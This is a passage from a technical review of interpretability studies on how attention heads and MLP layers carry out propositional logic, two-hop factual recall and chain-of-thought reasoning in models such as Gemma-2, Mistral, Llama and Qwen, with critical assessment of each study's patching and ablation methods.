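The main experiments concern the first word of this answer. Before writing "A", the model has to find the rule that ends in C, look up A and B, and pick the one that determines whether C is true. When a model gets an "or" problem wrong, this word is always wrong. In the test problems D is always true, so A is never the only true premise, and the model needs the question to choose between the two rules.

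Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof and answer about 83% of the time, and Mistral-7B about 70%. Both models did worse with "and", so the researchers analysed them only on "or" problems. Mistral's difficulty was with the longer rule, since it was right 96% of the time when the question was about E. The problems for Gemma-2-27B also included "and". The paper's main text gives that model's accuracy as 86%, but an appendix describes it as nearly perfect.

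### Separating queries, keys and values

To find the heads, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E and left the rest of the prompt alone. The answer should then begin with "D". They patched activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved. If $\Delta$ is the logit of "D" minus the logit of "A", the score is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{C}}{\Delta_{E} - \Delta_{C}}$$

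which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model now favours "D" as strongly as when the question is about E.

Patching a head's whole output shows that the head matters, but not why. The researchers therefore patched its queries, keys and values separately. If patching the query changes the answer, the question affects where the head attends. If only patching the value does, the head attends to the same place under both questions but collects different information there. Patching keys had almost no effect in this experiment, because the rules and facts come before the question and so have identical keys in both runs.

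The result for Gemma-2-9B was a circuit of 13 heads in four families.

| Family | Heads | Attend from | Attend mainly to | Part that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | "C" in the question | "C" at the end of its rule | Query |
| Rule-moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | Colon before the answer | "C" in the question and the next two tokens | Value |
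| Fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | Colon before the answer | "A is true" | Query |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | Colon before the answer | "A" in the rules and facts | Query |

At "C" in the question, head 19.11 puts over 85% of its attention on the last variable of the matching rule and stores information about that rule at that "C". At the colon that ends the prompt, head 23.6 puts about half of its attention on the same "C", five times as much as on any other token, and so copies the rule information to the colon. Head 26.12 then puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence "A is true", and head 30.9 puts about 80% on the variable A, which the model outputs. These percentages exclude attention to the solved examples.

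The links between the families of heads resemble those in GPT-2 small's name circuit. The rule-locating heads' output becomes part of the rule-moving heads' values (V-composition). The moved information then changes the queries of later heads (Q-composition).

The four families of heads overlap in depth. Head 20.7 moves rule information before three of the four rule-locating heads have run, so it can pass on only information located by 19.11 or an earlier component. In Mistral-7B, head 14.26 belongs to two families because it locates the rule when it acts at the question and processes facts when it acts at the colon.

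Both smaller models reuse some of these heads later in the proof. After "A is true", the model has to state the rule, and patching at that point again finds rule-locating and decision heads.

### Changing the rules and the facts

Testing the keys requires a different experiment, because keys in the rules section can differ between two prompts only if the prompts differ before the question. Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and patched the rules section's keys from the swapped prompt into the original. A head that finds a rule by its keys should then attend to the wrong position.

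In Gemma-2-9B, the strongest effects came from the keys of heads 17.9, 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12. The last three are rule-locating heads, but 17.9 is not in the circuit. In Mistral-7B, the keys of the rule-locating heads again had the strongest effects.

Another experiment exchanged the truth values of A and B, so that the answer to the question about C should begin with "B". In Mistral-7B, only one group of keys in the facts section had a large effect, with a score of about 0.34. Heads 16.12 to 16.15, two of which are fact-processing heads, share these keys. Patching the decision heads' own keys had little effect, but patching the query of decision head 19.8 at the colon gave a score of about 0.28. So the truth values affect where the fact-processing heads attend, and the output of those heads then affects the decision heads' queries.

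In Gemma-2-9B, several circuit heads responded to the change, but so did heads 23.13 and 27.15, which are not in the circuit. Head 23.13 reliably finds the right fact for questions about E but not for questions about C. Head 27.15 appears to move information about truth values towards the end of the prompt, though the researchers did not test this.

### What the 13 heads restore

For the sufficiency test, the researchers let only the circuit heads run normally from the question onwards and fixed all the remaining heads at their outputs for the other question. They then measured the logit difference between the correct first word and the one for the other question, and divided it by the intact model's difference. Each experiment used 60 prompts unless they state otherwise.

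| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The scale runs from −1 to 1 because the replacements come from a run with a different right answer. With every head fixed, no information about the current question can reach the colon, so the model answers the other question and scores −1. A score of 0 is halfway between the two answers. On the normalised scale used for other circuits, where the empty circuit scores 0, Gemma's ratio of 0.94 becomes (0.94 + 1)/2, or 97%.

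The same conversion gives 59% for the circuit without its fact-processing heads, so Gemma still slightly prefers the right variable to the one from the other rule. Hong and colleagues write that removing any one family of heads leaves the circuit with almost no effect, which fits the rule-locating and decision heads but not the fact-processing heads. The decision heads may be able to use some of the moved rule information directly.

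The 94% result shows that information about which variable the question names reaches the answer mostly through these 13 heads. This is a substantial result for a 9-billion-parameter model, but it covers only part of the problem.

The score compares "A" with "D", the first words of two different proofs. It therefore shows that the circuit chooses the right rule, but it barely tests whether the circuit prefers "A" to "B", the step that requires knowing what "or" means. The evidence for that step comes from exchanging the truth values, which also identified heads outside the circuit.

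The test also lets every head, including the hundreds outside the circuit, process the rules and facts normally. Both runs are identical up to the question, so fixing a head's output before that point replaces it with the same output.

The MLP layers are free to respond throughout the test. Patching them one at a time mostly gave scores below 0.1, so the researchers call them relatively unimportant, except for the first, which seems to refine the token embeddings. But an MLP layer that does the same essential work for both questions would score 0. Patching single layers can also miss what several do together, as removing single MLP layers did in GPT-2 small's name task. The test therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that a very small fraction of Gemma's parameters takes part in solving a problem.

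### Logical operators in the 27-billion-parameter model

Gemma-2-27B has heads of the same four kinds, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the logits directly instead of working through the decision heads. The fact-processing heads in the 9B model have only weak direct effects, so Hong and colleagues describe the larger model's circuit as more parallel.

They also looked for heads that distinguish "and" from "or". With A true and B false, a proof about "A or B implies C" starts with "A", because one true premise is enough. If the rule says "A and B", the proof starts with "B", because B is false and so C is undetermined. The researchers changed only this word in the prompt and patched head outputs from the question onwards. Besides heads of the kinds already described, they found two, 23.13 and 23.31, that attend to the queried rule and specifically to its "and" or "or". These have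 the strongest direct effects on the decision heads' queries. Two earlier heads, 20.16 and 22.13, also attend to the operator and feed into those two heads.

This experiment comes closer to testing logic than changing the question does, because it compares "A" with "B" and the right choice depends on the operator. It doesn't show that such heads appear only in larger models, because the 9B model never had to tell "and" from "or" in the main experiments, so any such heads would have had no measurable effect. The same difference in tasks could explain part of the extra parallelism. The researchers also examined the 27B model less thoroughly because of limited computing power.

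### Three-layer models trained on the task

For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers on a version of the problem with one more step in each chain. The smallest model that always reached perfect accuracy had three layers with three heads each.

At the variable in the question, the second layer of this model writes a direction that indicates which kind of chain the question concerns. For a chain without "and" or "or", the heads in the third layer put over 90% of their attention on that position. The residual stream there already contains the right first word, which a linear classifier could read with over 97% accuracy. For the chain with an operator, the third layer puts less than 5% of its attention on that position and attends to the rules and facts instead.

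Subtracting the average direction from the second layer's output switched the model's mode, so that when asked about the simple chain, it consistently gave the right first word for the chain with the operator. Adding the direction shifted the third layer's attention the opposite way, but the model then usually failed to name the start of the simple chain. The direction thus controls where the third layer attends but does not supply the answer.

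For a chain with an operator, the first two layers produce only a partial answer. A classifier applied to their output predicts some true variable if the operator is "or" and some false variable if it is "and". The third layer identifies the two variables that start the right chain and selects the correct one. Finding the rule, using the facts and choosing the word all happen together in this layer, so the small model has no counterpart to the separate families of heads in Gemma.

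### Whether the models wait for the question

Hong and colleagues call the large models' reasoning "lazy" because they think the models do little with the rules and facts until the question arrives. A model could instead draw conclusions while reading. By the end of the facts, it could already have stored that C is true because A is true, and it would only need to retrieve that result to answer the question.

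Changing the question cannot distinguish these possibilities. Attention looks only backwards, so if $q$ is the position of the variable in the question, then in every layer $\ell$

$$x_j^{\ell}(\text{question about } C) = x_j^{\ell}(\text{question about } E) \quad \text{for all } j < q$$

Patching one into the other has no effect at these positions, however much the model computes there, so the search could only find a circuit that starts at the question. The paper partly concedes this by narrowly defining a reasoning circuit as one that must respond to the question, and by noting that earlier layers may do considerable processing of the rules and facts before the circuit begins.

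The experiments that alter the facts show that heads acting after the question still use truth values stored at the fact positions, which would be unnecessary if the model simply retrieved a conclusion it had already reached. Some processing must happen earlier, though, because the token "A" precedes "is true" and its position therefore cannot contain A's truth value. A later token in the sentence presumably has to combine "A" with "is true" so that a later head can look up A and find that it is true.

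The contrast with the three-layer model doesn't settle the question either. The researchers consider that model less lazy because its second layer already holds a partial or complete answer. They read this answer at the variable in the question or at the end of the prompt, so although it appears in an early layer, its position in the text is after the rules and facts. When the question was about the chain with an operator, classifiers at these positions could recover the other chain's answer at most 33% of the time, so the small model shows no sign of holding both answers.

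Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, tested the timing more directly, with a different task and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had to pick an item of a given kind, such as a fruit, from a list. When the question came after the list, certain heads in the middle layers encoded the criterion in their queries at the end of the prompt. Moving these queries into a prompt for picking a vehicle from another list made the model pick the fruit in that list instead. This worked in 86% of tests with object categories.

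When the question came first, moving the queries worked poorly, because the model could check each item as it read it and stored the result with the item. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model can filter a list either way, depending on whether the question comes before or after the list. The logic prompts always put the question last, so the models can't check facts against it as they read them. Their laziness on these prompts may therefore be due more to the prompt layout than to how they reason in general.

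Changing the facts and rules can also reveal heads that changing the question misses. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, which solved longer problems by writing out their steps. They patched heads at the altered facts and rules, and separately at the token just before a decision. Heads that mattered at the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that mattered at decisions. This shows that some heads important for a deduction act on the premises themselves. It doesn't establish that the early heads draw conclusions, since a head that only passes on an altered fact would also score highly.

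When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed about 3% of the heads, covering both groups, the share of correct steps fell almost to nothing in every model. Zeroing the same number of random heads reduced it far less. Zeroing the selected heads also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test more than zeroing random heads did, so the selected heads are not used only for logic.

### Eleven rules in four models

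*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with fewer distractions but more kinds of logic, and examines how models process the whole prompt. It tests Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 11 types of rule, including De Morgan's laws, under which "not A or not B" is equivalent to "not both A and B". A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false and asks for the value of "not A or not B". The model must answer "True" or "False" at once, without a proof. In two-step prompts, it first has to work out an intermediate variable.

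Every problem appeared in two layouts, with either the facts or the logical expression first. The Qwen models were right about 87% of the time with the facts first and about 74% with the expression first. Llama and Mistral scored between 60% and 67%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The analysis covers only pairs of prompts in which a model answered both the original and an altered version correctly, so the results don't describe how the models fail. With the facts first, this left about three quarters of the pairs for the Qwen models but only 35–38% for Llama and Mistral.

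Chen and colleagues divided each prompt into facts, expression and query. One layer at a time, they replaced the attention output, the MLP output or both at every token of one part with the average over the whole prompt. Replacing the outputs at the facts did the most damage in early layers, at the expression in middle layers, and at the query in late layers. The ranges overlapped, so only their order is meaningful. This order was the same in all four models, for one and two steps, and for all three kinds of replacement.

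Part of this order is unavoidable. In the last layer, only the output at the final token can still affect the answer, so importance has to shift towards the end of the prompt. But this doesn't determine whether the facts or the expression matter first. When the prompt put the expression before the facts, the facts still mattered in earlier layers, although the stages moved closer together. This suggests that depth doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

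To trace the information, Chen and colleagues changed one fact so that the answer flipped, then patched the residual stream token by token. When the facts came first, the effect was concentrated at the fact's truth value in early layers, the last token of the expression in middle layers, and the last token of the query in late layers. They call these boundary tokens because each ends a segment of the prompt. Other tokens had little effect. When the expression came first, patching its last token had no effect, and they point out that it could not have, since that token comes before the altered fact. Patching has the same limitation when only the question changes, so it cannot detect the model's reading of the facts.

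The truth values also remained important in late layers, especially in two-step problems. Within each model and layout, patching the truth values in late layers tended to restore more of the right answer for rules that were harder for the model, with an average correlation of 0.45. The models apparently go back to the facts when a problem is difficult, which fits the evidence from Mistral and Gemma that heads look up facts late.

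The researchers sorted heads into three roles by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to commas, transmission heads gather information within a segment, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to truth values. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, they replaced the outputs of 32 heads of one role with averages and measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. This difference fell by 0.58 for fact-retrieval heads, 0.51 for transmission heads and 0.21 for splitting heads. It rose by 0.05 for 32 heads outside these roles.

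That control is limited because the researchers selected heads whose removal hurts performance before assigning them roles, while the control heads came from outside that selection. The comparison is better evidence that the selected heads matter than of what each role does. In Llama, removing eight heads of any role was enough to lower accuracy to the same floor of about 55%, and Mistral was also sensitive to the removal of random heads. Across models, the order of the stages is therefore better established than the roles of individual heads.

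### How the two accounts fit together

The two studies, which measure different things, seem to put the steps in opposite orders. One goes from the question to the rule and then to the facts, while the other starts with the facts and ends with the query.

| | Hong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two rules and start a proof | Evaluate one expression |
| Main intervention | Change the variable in the question | Disrupt one part of the prompt, or change a fact |
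| What it can detect | Processing that depends on the question | Where and at what depth each part of the prompt matters |
| MLP layers | Patched singly, but left running in the sufficiency test | Disrupted alone and together with attention |

A model can process a fact's tokens in its early layers, process the question, find the relevant rule and then attend to the fact again in a later layer. The order from question to fact describes how the later heads select the tokens they attend to, while the order from facts to query describes how long each part of the prompt continues to affect the answer. The evaluation task has no competing rule, so it would not reveal a rule-locating step even in a model that has one.

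In each study, later heads return to stored facts, and tokens at the end of a segment carry information about what came before. In Gemma, the rule-locating heads also attend to the full stop after the rule, and the rule-moving heads also read the two tokens after the variable in the question. Chen and colleagues found the strongest effects at these kinds of positions.

The two studies give different impressions of how sparse the computation is. Hong and colleagues needed 13 heads to account for the effect of changing the question in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues assigned roles to 370 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B with the facts first, almost a third, although many of those may contribute little. The studies differ in their models and tasks, and also in how much of the computation they try to explain. Passing on which variable the question names needs far fewer heads than reading the premises,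 tracking the truth values and applying the operator.

The largest gap in both accounts is the role of the MLP layers. Disrupting these layers alone reproduces the order of facts, expression and query, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they play only a limited part. But this finding doesn't show whether they store truth values, apply "and" and "or", or combine the results at the end.

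## Two-step factual questions and written chains of thought

Unlike the logic problems, which give every fact in the prompt, the question "What is the capital of the country Rod Laver comes from?" requires a model to recall from its weights that Laver, a tennis player, is Australian and that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Researchers call Australia the bridge entity because it is the result of the first lookup and the starting point of the second. Attention heads can move information about the bridge entity between positions, but recalling the facts depends largely on MLP layers.

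### Two lookups in one pass

Researchers often describe an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values. In its simplest form, the layer adds

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f\left(k_i^{T} x\right) v_i$$

to the residual stream, where neuron $i$ responds to the direction $k_i$ and writes the vector $v_i$. Neurons that respond to "Australia" together with "capital" could write a vector that raises the logit of "Canberra". But an MLP layer reads only one position at a time, so a head has to bring the two together first.

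Suppose the prompt is "Rod Laver's country's capital is". At "Laver", MLP layers add stored information about the player. At "country", heads collect this information and later layers turn it into "Australia". At "capital", other heads collect "Australia", and still later layers have to produce "Canberra".

*Back Attention* (2025) locates these stages by depth. For single facts, layers 7–20 supplied information about an entity, and layers 20–31 combined it with the relation to give the answer. In a two-step question, the upper layers produce the bridge entity, and the lower layers are then needed again to supply information about it. When the model answered wrongly, heads picked up the bridge information only at layer 28, which left only layers 28–31 to use it. The model then tended to answer with the bridge itself, which would be "Australia" for a question about the capital of Laver's country.

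*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this explanation with back-patching, which inserts a vector from a late layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. This often produced the right answer, so lateness is part of the problem. The test doesn't show why lateness matters, because back-patching gives the model more layers to compute with and also returns the bridge to layers that store facts. Either change could help.

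The model may also represent the bridge entity in the wrong form for the second step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that learning "Laver is Australian" teaches a model to represent Australia as an output, with a vector that raises the logit of its name. Looking up the country's capital may require the representation that Australia has when it appears in the text. This could explain why models often fail at two-step questions unless they can write out the steps.

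### Facts missing from the upper layers

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled what a model learned by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step combinations of these facts, but left 5% of the facts out of the combinations, so the model learned those facts only on their own. They then tested it on new combinations and repeated the experiment with a looped model, whose top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four.

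| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Held out | Seen in combinations | Over 80% | 97% |
| Seen in combinations | Held out | Near 0% | 97% |
| Held out | Held out | Near 0% | 84% |

By layer 5, the vector at the first relation represented the bridge. To find out which layers' heads used it, the researchers blocked attention in three layers at a time. In two-step questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6–8 brought accuracy almost to zero, while blocking it in lower layers had almost no effect. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to its entity greatly reduced accuracy when it was done in lower layers, but had little effect in layers 6–8.

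This explains the failures. When the model learns a fact on its own, the answer is ready by layer 5, so training does not also store the fact in layers 6–8. Those layers learn a fact only from combinations in which it comes second. Three layers were enough for the second lookup when they contained the fact, so this model failed because of where the facts were stored, not because too few layers were left.

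Two repairs support the explanation. Accuracy improved when the researchers trained the upper layers directly on the held-out facts, using internal vectors as input instead of tokens. The second repair was a looped model, in which whatever the lower half learns is automatically available in the upper half. The looped model's exact accuracy is less certain, because an appendix gives about 60% for two held-out facts instead of 84%. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped models reached 62–66% in the same condition.

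These were small models trained from scratch. Pretraining data repeats the same fact in many contexts, so a pretrained model's upper layers may learn facts that the upper layers of these models did not.

### Heads that carry the bridge

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the heads that carry the bridge in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, keeping only those where the model could recall both facts separately and could not answer from an incomplete version, such as "What is the capital of Rod Laver?" Without writing out steps, Llama answered 35% of the remaining English questions correctly and Qwen 41%, so the difficulty is not limited to small models.

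Some heads help with any answer. To separate these from heads that carry the bridge, the researchers compared three kinds of question:

- "What is Rod Laver's nationality?" requires finding the bridge (F).
- The two-step question requires finding the bridge and using it (T).
- "What is the capital of Australia?" supplies the bridge (S).

They estimated each head's importance $I$ for each kind from gradients, put the three values on a common scale $z$, and computed

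$$\text{score}(h) = z(I_F) + z(I_T) - z(I_S)$$

In an invented example, a head with an importance of 2 for F and T but 0 for S scores 4. A head with an importance of 2 for all three still scores 2, so the subtraction penalises general-purpose heads without excluding them. In practice, ranking heads by T alone gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96), while doubling the penalty for S left just over a quarter of the original candidates. The separation is therefore incomplete and depends heavily on the weights given to the three questions.

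Heads that ranked highly in all five languages formed a general group. For each language except English, the researchers then selected the best of the remaining heads. They kept a head only if removing it alone made the right answer less likely, which left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model.

The language-specific heads also had to pass a test in which the researchers inserted the hidden state from a head's layer into a prompt that makes the model describe an unknown "x". With a state from the Korean version of the Laver question, Llama described Australia. This shows that the layer contained the bridge, but not that the head in question wrote it. A head also needed only one success in several trials to pass. Requiring three out of five would have reduced Llama's Korean, Chinese and Spanish groups from a combined 28 heads to one.

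The researchers then replaced each group's outputs with averages and measured how much the loss on the right answer rose. In a separate experiment, they doubled the general heads' outputs on questions the model had answered correctly in English but not in the other language. Each cell lists the result for Llama first, then Qwen.

| Language | Rise in loss without general heads | Rise in loss without language-specific heads | Errors corrected by doubling general heads |
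|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.07 / 1.15 | 0.12 / 0.65 | 41.0% / 23.0% |
| Chinese | 1.98 / 1.02 | 0.08 / 0.93 | 51.5% / 31.7% |
| Japanese | 1.68 / 0.92 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 51.7% / 12.0% |
| Spanish | 1.87 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.54 | 36.9% / 34.8% |

In Korean, removing Llama's general heads lowered the typical probability of the right answer from 49% to 6%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers never raised the loss by more than 0.053. Each model therefore relies on some of the same heads in every language tested. Language-specific heads matter much more in Qwen than in Llama, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to their training languages.

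The groups for different languages shared almost no heads, which Kim and colleagues interpret as evidence of separate circuits. But their procedure had already moved the heads that ranked highly in every language into the general group, so low overlap among the remaining heads is less surprising.

The ablations of whole groups used only two-step questions, which is a larger gap. Removing heads that a model needs for any short answer would hurt performance just as much. Removing the general heads on one-step questions like "What is the capital of Australia?" would show whether they specifically carry the bridge entity.

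Doubling the general heads corrected more errors than doubling random heads, which corrected 10% on average in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Doubling the general heads also made 10–13% of the right answers wrong. These heads' outputs were about equally large whether the model succeeded or failed, so a weak signal does not explain the errors. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the heads write in the wrong direction when the model fails.

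### Writing the bridge down

If a model can write before it answers, it can first produce "Laver is from Australia." Each generated token becomes part of the input and starts a new pass through the layers. The model embeds "Australia" like any other token, so it can look up the capital in the same layers it uses for a direct question about Australia. This solves the problem of identifying Australia too late in the layers to look up its capital, and also any problem with the form in which the later layers represent it.

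Without writing, a result cannot return to earlier layers. A head in layer 10 reads other positions as they were when they entered layer 10, so it can never read a result that appeared in layer 28. Writing a token takes that result back to the start. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest chain of layers that can contribute to the next token grows from

$$L \quad \text{to} \quad L\,(T+1)$$

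If a 32-layer model writes ten tokens before its answer, the computation can pass through 352 layers in sequence instead of 32. Each written token carries at most about 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000, but later heads can also read the internal vectors at all the earlier positions.

In a single pass, the intermediate result, Australia, therefore has to appear in an early enough layer and at a position that later heads can read. If the model writes out this step, Australia is also in the text, where every layer of the next pass can use it.

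In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how attention heads in Llama-2-7B use written chains of thought. They used invented creatures so that the model could not rely on stored facts. In one prompt, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to answer whether Max is bright. After several solved examples, the model writes out the steps: "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a tumpus."

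The researchers divided the answers into ten subtasks, in which the model decides what to write next, copies a statement or draws an inference. The heads they selected for inference worked for all ten subtasks, although they had expected a separate circuit for each kind of subtask. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90% of its accuracy, a much larger share than in the circuit for names in GPT-2 small.

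When the model wrote "tumpus" in "Max is a tumpus", some heads collected the word from the question and others from the sentence the model had just written. More heads read the model's own text at this inference step than at most others. A few collected the word from the solved examples, where it had a different role. Tracing attention shows that heads find the answer in several places, including the written steps, but not how much the answer depends on each.

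Depth still matters within each pass, since all the heads that wrote the answer were in layer 16 or later, about halfway through the model. A classifier could tell from the vectors of two creatures whether the prompt linked them, increasingly well through the earlier layers and best in layers 10–15. The boundary may be less sharp than these results suggest, because Dutta and colleagues identified answer-writing heads by applying the unembedding to their outputs. This method can miss early heads that represent the answer in another form.

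### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Companies now train models to write long chains of thought. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares how three kinds of training change the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In distillation, it learns to imitate solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

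The reinforcement method, GRPO, compares solutions to the same problem with each other. If solution $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right, and a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

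The researchers used gradients to extract a circuit before and after training, and counted a head as new if it appeared only in the circuit after training. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original circuit had 56 heads. Distillation added 32 heads, supervised fine-tuning 34, and GRPO 19 or 20, depending on the training data. During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared in the first 100 steps, and most remained. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

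This contrast may not hold for other models. In Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO added many more heads after step 500, and Park and colleagues describe the result as closer to that of supervised fine-tuning.

To find the circuits, they contrasted a problem followed by the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the same problem followed by the original model's more formal opening. A head could therefore enter the circuit because it responds to this difference in style, even if it doesn't help solve the problem. Some heads may also enter or drop out of a circuit by chance, since Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches can return different circuits for the same kind of input.

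The researchers tested whether the new heads matter by ablation, setting 5–10 heads at a time to zero in two distilled models and measuring the percentage of problems solved on AIME and on AMC, an easier competition.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New after distillation | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
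| Only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered both scores, but the drop on AIME was only one problem out of 30. Removing heads from the original circuit lowered the AMC score more. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME score. These results don't show that the new heads are especially important for reasoning.

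Larger effects are hard to interpret too. When the researchers zeroed about ten of the heads that supervised fine-tuning had added, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 56% to 0.1%. A drop this large may mean that zeroing the heads damaged the model in general. In a small trial, the researchers replaced head outputs with their averages instead of zeros. Doing this to new heads or to original heads lowered the distilled 1.5B model's AMC score by the same amount, from about 60 to 50. They chose zero ablation partly because using averages distinguished the two groups so poorly.

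Scaling the output of heads gave equally mixed results. Halving the output of a group of GRPO heads in the original model lowered its AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 but raised its MATH score from 56 to 63. Increasing the output by 30% also lowered AIME to 3.3 and raised MATH to 60.2. So these heads do not control a single reasoning ability that improves as their output increases.

Qwen3-8B gives a clearer comparison, because users can turn its written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only with reasoning on, but many that were active only with it off. With reasoning off, zeroing some of these heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. Turning reasoning on raised the AIME score to 80.0, a far larger effect than that of any change the researchers made to the heads.
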